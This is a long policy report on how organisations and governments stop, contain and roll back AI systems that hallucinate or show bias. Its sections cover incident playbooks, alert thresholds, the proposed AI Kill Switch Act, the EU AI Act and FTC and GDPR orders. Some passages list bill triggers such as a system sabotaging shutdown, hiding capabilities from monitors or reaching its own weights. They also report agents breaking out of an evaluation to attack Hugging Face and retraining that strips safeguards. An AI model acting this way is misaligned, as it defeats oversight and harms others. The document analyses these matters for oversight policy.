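Legal publishers have had more success at containing false text. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge punished two lawyers for citing invented cases and attached one of the fake cases to his decision as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, at first included the full text of the fake case and linked it to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image that users couldn't search or click, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both now put a warning on decisions that discuss suspect citations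 and try not to link those citations, although they have sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same reference number.

By June 2026, Lexis had put such warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had mentioned the fake case, while disciplining another lawyer. The warnings work because citations have a standard form and two companies control most of the places where lawyers would come across them. Nobody has comparable control over false statements that people have copied from a chatbot into emails, school essays or web pages.

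### What it takes to reopen a decision

To undo the effects of a fault, an organisation must first know what its system did. Suppose the shop discovers that its chatbot used last year's returns policy for 14 days. At 1,000 answers a day, it gave 14,000 answers. If the shop kept them, a clerk can search for those about return deadlines, perhaps 700, and write to those customers. If it didn't, the shop must either write to everyone or wait for complaints.

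The record has to contain the chatbot's answer, because asking the same question again may not reproduce it. The software draws words at random, and the developer may have changed the model since. The record also needs the customer's question, the model version, the standing instructions and the documents the software retrieved, or nobody can tell which layer caused the error and when it began. This information is often missing in court cases. In about four fifths of the American cases involving lawyers, Charlotin's database doesn't identify the AI tool, so the tool's developer couldn't use the entry to trace the fault or warn other users.

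At the warehouse, even a complete record can show only which 2,000 people the tool ranked while it was biased, so the employer would have to reconsider all 1,430 rejected applicants. That includes both groups, since reconsidering only one would be unfair to the other. At one minute per résumé, roughly the time participants had in the hiring experiment, this would take about 24 hours. That is a modest amount of work for an employer, but the job may be gone by then, and the most the employer could offer is an interview for the next vacancy or some money.

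The people affected need to hear about the fault, and they need a right to a fresh decision. If they have to ask for that decision, many won't get one. Green points out that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and that many don't know about the right or lack the means to use it. An applicant whom the warehouse never called has no reason to suspect the ranking. The employer can contact the applicants if it kept their details, but those records would expose them if someone stole the data.

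The second reviewer should judge the résumé from the original documents and record her reasons before seeing the first result. If a recruiter opens a file marked "rank 812 of 1,000", automation bias may lead her to repeat the earlier decision. Reviewing the documents takes longer than approving that decision, so an employer that promises fresh decisions has to keep enough recruiters to make them.

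## Plans for graduated intervention

Reopening thousands of decisions costs far more than catching a fault early, but shutting a system down completely is also expensive, so an organisation benefits from having milder measures ready. O'Brien and colleagues offer the most developed plan for such measures. They sort their twenty restrictions into five classes, from banning individual users to shutting down the model, and want developers to combine them to suit each incident.

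The plan has four stages, adapted from incident response in cybersecurity. During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who may act and agrees on fallbacks with customers. During monitoring, it collects evidence from logs, regular tests, users and the news, and staff separate real incidents from false alarms. During execution, staff contain the damage and then look for its cause, while customers who can't do without the service switch to their fallbacks. During recovery, staff repair the model, test it, restore the service and work out why nobody caught the fault sooner.

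O'Brien and colleagues wrote the plan for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. In such cases a single output could do enormous harm, so any measure that reduces the number of dangerous outputs is valuable. With hallucination and bias, the good outputs matter as well, so a measure that removes good and bad outputs in equal proportion achieves little more than a partial shutdown.

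### What each restriction does to the error rate

The first class restricts users. A developer can ban particular people or groups, or limit the service to an approved list. This works against someone who misuses a model, but the shop's customers do nothing wrong when they ask about returns, and the chatbot would be just as unreliable for those who remained. An approved list could reduce harm if the users on it were experts who check the answers. A ban could increase the harm from bias, because banning the group that the system treats badly would leave that group with no service.

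The second class, limits on frequency, leaves the error rate unchanged. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are false and the developer halves the number of questions it accepts, it will give half as many false answers but also half as many true ones. A hiring tool that ranks half as many applicants will still favour the same group. O'Brien and colleagues suggest such limits to slow the production of misinformation, which makes sense when somebody is producing it on purpose.

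The third class, restrictions on capabilities and features, includes the measures most likely to change the rate, but some could raise it. A developer can shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. If the returns policy no longer fits, the chatbot will have to guess. Output filters can lower the rate, but only by catching the bad outputs that a detector can recognise. Developers can also try to remove a capability, for example by erasing a concept from the model's internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks did something similar with race, but making things up is not a separate capability that developers could remove this way.

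Limits on autonomy, which belong to the same class, reduce the harm from errors but not how often they occur. If the shop's chatbot can no longer issue refunds by itself, it will still promise as many wrong ones, but a clerk can stop the payment.

Restrictions on use, the fourth class, can lower the rate if the developer bans the uses where the model does worst or adapts the model to a narrower job. O'Brien and colleagues also include limits on tools, such as web browsing. These limits make sense for a model that might attack other computers, but they would probably increase hallucination, since models answer factual questions more accurately when they can search the web.

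Shutdown, the last class of intervention, stops both good and bad outputs. The fallback then produces its own errors and biases, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did.

O'Brien and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that some harms build up without a clear incident, which makes them harder to identify and act on, and they are unsure whether their restrictions would work against such harms. They mean broad effects on society, but a hiring tool that ranks one group slightly too low can also do harm without a visible incident.

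### What providers can already do

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for controlling AI models while they run and rated an off-switch "currently deployable", the highest of four ratings. The rating means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The complete mechanism may not exist or work reliably.

Ansari's evidence comes from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic says it can slow, suspend or end access for customers who violate its usage policy. OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model, and Google and Amazon have similar procedures for retiring services. Google can also revoke access to some powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable.

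A false or biased answer doesn't trigger any of these procedures. Ansari defines the switch's first step as limiting access after a provider detects misuse or has concerns about a model's capabilities. A shop chatbot that invents refund deadlines meets neither condition, because the shop hasn't misused the model and the error isn't a sign of dangerous capability. The provider could use the same controls to withdraw a model over hallucination, as Meta did with Galactica, but it would need a different reason to act and a different way to detect the fault.

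The milder controls are also in commercial use. Anthropic's standard limits range from 50 requests a minute for new customers to 4,000 for large ones, so throttling a customer takes little more than changing a number. Google lets customers adjust filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, but a factual error such as a wrong refund deadline fits none of these categories.

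The rating also depends on who is trying to get around the switch. Ansari considers twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles, such as user or developer. The off-switch is adequate against two of them, partly effective against five and inadequate against two, and the other three don't apply. The two that defeat it are a state-level organisation that runs the model on its own computers and a highly capable person who retrains the weights.

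Retraining can remove safeguards that the developer trained into a model and teach the model to avoid behaviour that would trigger other safeguards. The provider can still suspend the account if the retrained model runs on the provider's computers, although Ansari's cautious rating does not count this. When the model runs elsewhere, as with any copy of an open-weight model, there is no account for the provider to suspend.

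These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

### Guidance that names bias and hallucination

Some recent guidance on AI incidents mentions bias and hallucination but offers little advice on stopping them. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, lists algorithmic bias as a type of incident and tells teams to inspect outputs for bias and hallucinations. It also recommends that organisations write a playbook for bias, meaning a set of step-by-step instructions. But all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data. Its list of incidents includes hallucination only where someone exploits it, for instance to spread misinformation.

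CoSAI's measures for containing an incident include rolling back the model, switching off risky features, tightening filters and having people review outputs. For a simple chatbot, it also suggests lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. This could prevent some chance errors, but a model that has learned a false fact would repeat it more consistently, and semantic entropy would be less likely to detect it.

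Japan's AI Safety Institute (2026), in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, argues for containing a fault in the smallest possible unit instead of shutting down the whole system. Staff might disconnect one outside service or switch to another model. They first need to locate the fault, and the institute notes that a hallucination can be hard to tell apart from bad data or a faulty outside service. It warns that staff who can stop a system but can't see what went wrong will tend to shut down more than necessary.

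This is good advice for the shop's outdated policy page, which a clerk can remove without changing anything else. But if the false answer comes from the model's weights, the shop has to switch off the whole model. The institute illustrates its approach with hypothetical scenarios, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

Other guidance mostly tells organisations to look for the problem. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, written for state agencies, assigns an engineer or data scientist to check the model's behaviour, prompt logs and training data for drift or bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for complying with the EU AI Act, including how an employer will quickly detect errors and bias in a running system, and what fail-safe plans it has if the model comes from another company. These are the right questions,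 but an employer with 100 applicants a week can't detect a modest bias quickly.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call incident response for language-model systems that change over time an open problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks developing response plans third for cost-effectiveness among its proposals. It suggests, among other measures, returning to a version of the model known to be safe. After an attack, that can be the last version from before the attacker got in, but no earlier version of a language model is known to be free of hallucination.

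### A benefits assistant after a bad update

An example shows when the milder measures help. Suppose a government office runs an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day about benefits. An update raises its error rate from 1% to 4%, or from 100 wrong answers a day to 400. Housing benefit accounts for 30% of the questions and 70% of the errors. The office's staff can answer 2,000 questions a day, and for simplicity they make no mistakes.

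Blocking the topic would send 3,000 questions a day to the staff, who could answer 2,000 of them. This would prevent 280 wrong answers and leave 1,000 people without a reply. The table compares this with other measures and shows what would happen if the errors were spread evenly across all topics.

| Measure | Wrong answers, most on one topic | Wrong answers, spread evenly | Questions unanswered |
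|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the assistant running | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Halve the questions it accepts | 200 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Full stop | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Block housing benefit | 120 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Send 2,000 housing questions to staff | 213 | 320 | 0 |
| Rollback | about 100 | about 100 | 0 |

Rollback is the best single measure in both cases, if the old version is still available. But it may take a day, as it did at OpenAI, and the office could block housing benefit in the meantime. It would also bring back the old version's faults. If the update had introduced this year's benefit rates, the old version would quote last year's and could give far more than 100 wrong answers.

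If a rollback is impossible, the office has to weigh wrong answers against unanswered questions. Someone who gets no answer can try again tomorrow, but someone who wrongly hears that she doesn't qualify may never apply. Sending 2,000 housing questions to the staff leaves nobody without an answer, so the office should do at least that. Blocking the other 1,000 would prevent about 93 more wrong answers, but would leave about 11 questions unanswered for each one prevented. A full stop would prevent the last 120, but would leave another 58 questions unanswered for each. Blocking only the housing topic is therefore the best choice if the office considers a wrong answer between 11 and 58 times as bad as no answer.

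When errors fall evenly across topics, blocking one topic is never the best choice. Once the staff are fully occupied, the office leaves 25 questions unanswered for every wrong answer it prevents, whichever questions it blocks. The office should therefore leave the assistant to answer the other 8,000 questions if a wrong answer is less than 25 times as bad as no answer, and stop the assistant completely if it is more than 25 times as bad.

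Graduated measures depend on errors being concentrated somewhere that software can recognise. Hallucinations can be concentrated in this way, for instance if a model has little information about one benefit. But if a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong and the errors are spread across all subjects, there is nothing specific to block. Blocking a topic can also be unfair. If the worst topic were disability benefit, most of the 1,000 people left without an answer each day would probably be disabled people or their carers.

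### When software should act alone

O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for failures that move too fast for people to respond. In one of their invented scenarios, software cuts off most users when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions, and people see only about one in ten of them. If people marked every bad answer they saw, and the software counted the marks as a share of all answers, it would act only after about 30% of answers had gone wrong.

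Hallucination would be even harder to catch this way, because a person who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to mark it. The benefits office would do better to check a random sample. If its staff check 200 answers a day, they will find an average of two errors a day at the old rate of 1% and eight at the new rate of 4%.

A trigger set at five errors would have about a 90% chance of catching the bad update on the first day, but it would also go off by chance about once every 19 days. If each alarm automatically shut down the assistant for a day, the office would have about 19 needless shutdowns a year and leave about 150,000 questions unanswered. If harmful updates came twice a year, roughly nine out of ten shutdowns would be false alarms, and a manager would probably disable the trigger eventually.

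O'Brien and colleagues call this the "boy-who-cried-wolf" problem. They recommend several levels of alert and response, with higher thresholds for more drastic measures. At five errors, the office could have staff check a few hundred more answers the same day. At eight, software could send housing questions to the staff and begin a rollback. Chance alone would produce eight errors only about once every 1,000 days, while the bad update would reach that number within two days on average.

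Software can reasonably act by itself when an unnecessary action would do little damage and staff could easily reverse it. Shutting down the benefits assistant completely would do too much damage, so a person should make that decision, and someone must be available to make it. In the same scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the chief executive is asleep, so the security team's leader follows the playbook and orders the shutdown. They also point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it, and to Amazon, where customer service staff can pull a faulty product from sale.

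Checking a sample every day is too slow for a system that acts within seconds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that people or software be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the system can carry it out. If the benefits assistant could also approve payments, the office could meet this requirement by holding each payment until someone had checked it, but the office can't take back an answer that somebody has already read.

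### Rehearsing the stop and restarting

CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an incident, and practical drills that test and time containment and recovery. To practice for a hallucination, the office could put last year's benefit rates into a test copy of the assistant and time how long staff take to notice and remove them. The office should also test the switch on every topic it might need to block, since Cloudflare's switch failed the first time engineers used it on a new type of rule.

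Staff also need to practise the fallback. The plan for the benefits assistant assumes that they can answer 2,000 questions a day, but after a year of relying on the assistant they may manage only 500. Switching it off for a morning without warning would reveal any shortfall. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* goes further and requires that a system never become so entangled with other work that nobody can safely shut it down or roll it back. If that happens, the operator must make safe shutdown and rollback possible again before the system takes any more actions that affect safety. Few companies would readily accept this rule for a customer service chatbot, because they would have to keep paying staff they rarely need.

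Restarting requires evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the benefits office wants to be 95% sure that the repaired assistant gets fewer than 2% of its answers wrong. The office could check 1,000 answers and restart the assistant if no more than 12 were wrong. A version with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test about four times out of five. At 200 checks a day, the test would take five days. During that time, the assistant could draft answers for staff to check before sending. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases and checking a model against performance and fairness thresholds before it fully returns.

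A company that loses money every day its system is off will be tempted to restart early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts that guarantee uninterrupted service to include exceptions, so that a developer doesn't have to choose between breaking its promise and bringing back a dangerous model. They also suggest that outside auditors test the repair. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds a condition for restarting systems that have caused losses by acting faster than anyone could intervene. The operator must first review everything the system did in that time, remedy the harm and change the design so that it can't happen again.

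A biased hiring tool would take much longer to clear for a restart, because an employer may need months of applications to detect a modest gap between groups. The employer could test the repaired tool on old applications in an afternoon, but Amsterdam's model passed that kind of test and then wrongly flagged different groups when it was used on new applicants. It is safer to let the tool rank new applicants without showing the results to recruiters, who would have to do all the screening themselves until enough people had applied.

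## Legal powers to order a stop

Companies have financial reasons to stop their AI systems late and restart them early, so lawmakers have created, or are trying to create, powers to order a stop from outside. Whether such a power helps against hallucination or bias depends on what triggers it, whom it covers and what orders it allows. The newest powers mostly cover disasters. Older laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination cover ordinary harm, but stopping anything under them usually takes months or years.

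### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

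The bill sets two main tests for coverage. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

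The bill would not cover the shop with the returns policy, Amsterdam's Smart Check or most purpose-built hiring tools. If the shop's chatbot runs on a large commercial model, the bill would probably cover that model's developer. It is less clear whether the bill would cover open-weight models, because it applies only to companies that offer their systems through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or a "similar mechanism", and a download may not count as one.

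The revenue test may exclude new models, a gap that CISA could close by rule. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had earned nothing from that model in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 when the government ordered its suspension that month. Yet the sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to that episode.

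### Ten deaths or $100 million

The Secretary could issue an order only after finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.

2. It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

3. It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

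4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, such as red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Errors such as an invented refund deadline could add up to a lot of damage, even though a chatbot that makes them doesn't resist a shutdown or hide from a monitor. Suppose one company's chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. That is 730 million false answers a year. At an average loss of 14 cents each, the total would exceed $100 million, and one death for every 73 million false answers would mean ten deaths. The bill sets no period within which the deaths or losses must occur, and it doesn't rule out adding up separate cases.

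Proving such a total would be much harder than calculating it. Nobody records which users acted on a false answer. If a man reads a false answer that his liver test is normal and dies a year later, his illness and a missed appointment also contributed to his death. The bill also defines an incident as an "occurrence", which fits a single event better than a year of small errors.

When the harm is bias, a company could also argue that there was no economic damage overall, because another applicant got each lost job and earned the wages. If each lost job costs someone $5,000 in wages, and one interview in five leads to a job, $100 million in lost wages corresponds to 100,000 lost interviews. A tool with the warehouse tool's gap would cause that many after ranking about 3.3 million people from the disadvantaged group.

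Even if the Secretary won these arguments, the order would come too late for the people whose deaths or losses had triggered it.

### A false answer as a loss of control

The fourth kind of incident requires no minimum amount of damage, so a single output might qualify. The bill's examples of a loss of control include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. They also include a system that acts against its developer's or operator's instructions in connection with critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", which the bill doesn't define.

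If a hospital tells its assistant to give only doses from the hospital's drug list and the assistant makes up a dose, it has disobeyed an instruction in a setting where a mistake can kill. If that is enough, a single hallucination is a covered incident, and the Secretary could order a shutdown the same day. Bias could also qualify if an employer told a model to ignore race and it didn't, provided that hiring counts as high-stakes.

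But the examples illustrate a system that pursues an unintended goal, and a model that produces a wrong number isn't pursuing anything in the ordinary sense. This narrower reading fits the text better, and it also fits the sponsors' statements about systems that "go rogue". Under the broad reading, developers would have to report a wrong dose within 15 days of learning about it, and those whose large models are used in hospitals would probably file such reports constantly.

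Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which security incidents the bill covers. Under the bill's text, however, CISA could update only the definitions of companies and systems. A Secretary who preferred the broad reading would probably have to defend it in court.

The exemption for testing makes it unclear whether the bill would cover even the sort of emergency its sponsors have in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exemption may not apply once agents have left that environment.

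### What the Secretary could order

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures based on deployment corrections, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

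The power to suspend a pattern of use comes closest to helping with bias. It would apply to patterns that risk breaking the law, which could include ranking job applicants with a discriminatory model. But the Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, and the suspension would stop the ranking for every applicant, including those the model treated fairly.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would check this by audit or inspection.

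The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Companies that broke the general rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and those that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so each day of defiance could cost it about two weeks' revenue. A company with $50 billion a year in revenue takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours. Such a company might pay the fine for a while if it thought the order was mistaken, although the government could take it to court.

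### Arguments over the bill

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues that no current law guarantees that the most powerful AI companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. This is a good reason to require a switch. But unlike the rules for reactors, the bill does not explicitly require testing the switch before an emergency. CISA would publish standards for shutting systems down, but companies would not have to follow them.

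Supporters also claim the bill would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes and expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win more customers. This is plausible for software that moves money or runs machinery, but he offers no evidence. If he is right, those developers already have a reason to build the switch without a law.

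Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety, and that American developers might fall behind Chinese ones. The article reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so at least the drafting began before that disclosure.

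Thierer's objection about free speech matters more here. He considers a government switch over any information technology extremely dangerous if someone abuses it. The present bill limits that danger by requiring a specific kind of incident. If Congress added hallucination to the incidents that qualify, an official would have to decide which of a chatbot's answers were false, including answers about the government, before ordering it off.

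The suspension of Fable 5 showed that the government can already stop a model fast. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used national-security export controls. The government could hardly use the same power against a model for giving a wrong refund deadline or producing an unfair shortlist. When the commerce secretary withdrew the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on future releases (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

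Lieu's office calls this use of export law awkward. According to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a process set by statute. The bill would provide one, with a defined trigger, a right of appeal and a report to Congress. This process may be the bill's most useful contribution, since the large hosted services can already cut off access.

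### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists 12 cosponsors (ten of them Democrats) and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill.

Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, backed a required kill switch at an event with Lieu in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lieu joins the House leadership in January. But a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because a Republican remains in the White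 House.

Two competing bills would do no more about hallucination or bias. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide when to use it. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass Kennedy's bill quickly.

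Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug-prescription analysis. The question is fair, because a hallucination there could do great harm. But the same software may catch dangerous drug combinations, and shutting it down completely would end those warnings too.

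### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is already law, and it treats unfairness or inaccuracy in an AI system as a reason to intervene, at least in sensitive uses. It gives different people the power or duty to stop a system.

| Article | Who acts | When | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Person overseeing the system | Whenever they judge it necessary | Override an output or stop the system |
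| 20 | Provider | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | It has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend its use |
| 79 | National authority | It finds that a system poses such a danger and breaks the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall |
| 93 | European Commission | It considers action necessary and appropriate | Ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

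Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers. A recall also covers those who already have it, and can mean disabling their copies.

Articles 14, 20 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who may receive public benefits, so the warehouse tool and Smart Check would both count as high-risk under the Act. The shop's chatbot isn't high-risk, even if it often invents deadlines. The shop mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. An assistant that answers general questions about benefits probably isn't high-risk either, unless it also assesses whether someone qualifies.

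Article 14 comes very close to requiring a kill switch. Providers must design the system so that the person overseeing it can halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe state is clear for a machine that cuts metal, but less so for hiring software. If a recruiter stops the warehouse tool halfway through 2,000 applications, half of the applicants have a rank from a possibly biased system and the rest have none. A safe state would probably mean holding all 2,000 decisions until recruiters had read the applications, but the Act leaves this to the provider and the employer. The button also stops the whole system, and a person who sees one file at a time will rarely know when to press it.

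Bias can clearly trigger Article 20. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. If a provider learns that its hiring tool still discriminates, it has reason to think the tool violates the Act, so it must act immediately. Hallucination can also trigger Article 20, because a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and its provider must state its level of accuracy in the instructions. But the Act doesn't set a minimum level, so a provider whose system gives false answers 2% of the time may be complying if it accurately states that error rate.

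Article 79 lets an authority act when the provider doesn't. The authority investigates the system and, if it breaks the Act, gives the company a deadline of at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, and the ban or restriction may later extend to the rest of the EU. Under a separate article, the authority can demand changes to a high-risk system that follows all the rules but still endangers people's rights.

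The deadline starts only after the investigation, which has no fixed length. If the employer receives 100 applicants a week from each group, the authority would need about eight months of figures to distinguish the warehouse tool's gap from chance. Unlike a single employer, an authority could combine figures from several employers that use the same tool.

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as the one behind the shop's chatbot. It allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a serious risk that affects the EU as a whole, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

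This power is poorly suited to hallucination. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, but small models also make things up, often more frequently. The code of practice that several large developers have signed names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the Act's definition mentions public health and fundamental rights, so the Commission might have a case if a very widely used model gave dangerous medical advice. That case would be easier to make if the model had become markedly worse than its rivals.

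### When the European powers begin

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU's Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. Articles 14, 20 and 26 don't bind the provider of a hiring tool or the employer who uses it until December 2027. Even then, older tools will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply later.

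National authorities have had their powers under Article 79 since August 2026, but few of the Act's duties apply to a biased hiring tool until the high-risk rules begin. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models also began in August 2026. Neither the Commission nor any national authority seems to have publicly ordered a withdrawal under these powers so far, so nobody knows how quickly they will work.

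### Deleting a model

US regulators have forced companies to destroy AI models, usually because of how the companies obtained the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it had accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos, as well as photos it had kept from closed accounts.

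Deletion is the most complete way to stop a model, but an order to delete depends on how the developer obtained the training data, not on the quality of the model's output. A developer could have to delete an excellent model because it took the data unlawfully, yet be allowed to keep one that constantly makes things up because it paid for all the training data. A replacement trained on lawful data would still have gaps in its knowledge and some tendency to fill them with guesses.

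The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 came much closer to an order against bias. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the customers' images and any models built from them.

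The order was based on Rite Aid's failure to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy, so it didn't require proof of illegal discrimination. A similar case against a careless user of a hiring tool or a chatbot seems possible. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the order.

The FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, shows how much an order to stop an AI feature depends on who runs the agency. Rytr had a feature that wrote customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, and in 2024 it barred the company from offering such a feature. The order was a rare attempt to stop one feature over false output while leaving the rest of the service alone. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order after concluding that the original complaint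 did not meet the legal requirements.

### False statements about people

European data protection law covers some hallucinations that the AI Act doesn't. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and processing to be fair, and it lets national authorities order data to be corrected or deleted, or ban processing temporarily or permanently. It applies to models of any size, but only to information about people. The false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a murderer could be covered, but a wrong refund deadline would not be, because it isn't personal data.

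On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Among other things, it objected to the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of age checks, and it noted that ChatGPT's information about people was not always correct. OpenAI blocked users in Italy from ChatGPT the next day. This may be the closest any authority has come to using a kill switch partly because of hallucination.

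The service came back on 28 April with the fault still in it. OpenAI had added an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to ask it to delete inaccurate data about them. It told the authority that correcting the inaccuracies was technically impossible for the time being. The authority could have kept the ban until OpenAI solved that problem, but Italians would have lost the whole service for an unknown length of time.

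The same authority has tried to correct an unfair algorithm without stopping it. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million over the software that rated its riders and assigned their work. It ordered the company to check the software for errors and discrimination, and gave it months to make the changes. This approach keeps deliveries going, but riders the software treats unfairly continue to lose work until the company finishes the changes.

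European data protection authorities can also order a company to delete a model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board took the view that they may do so if the model was developed with unlawfully processed personal data and milder measures would not be enough. An authority would need a very strong case that deletion was proportionate for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

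### Discrimination law

Discrimination law is the only one of these instruments written to address unequal treatment, and it covers employers whether they rely on a language model, a spreadsheet or a manager's judgment. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other laws cover age and disability.

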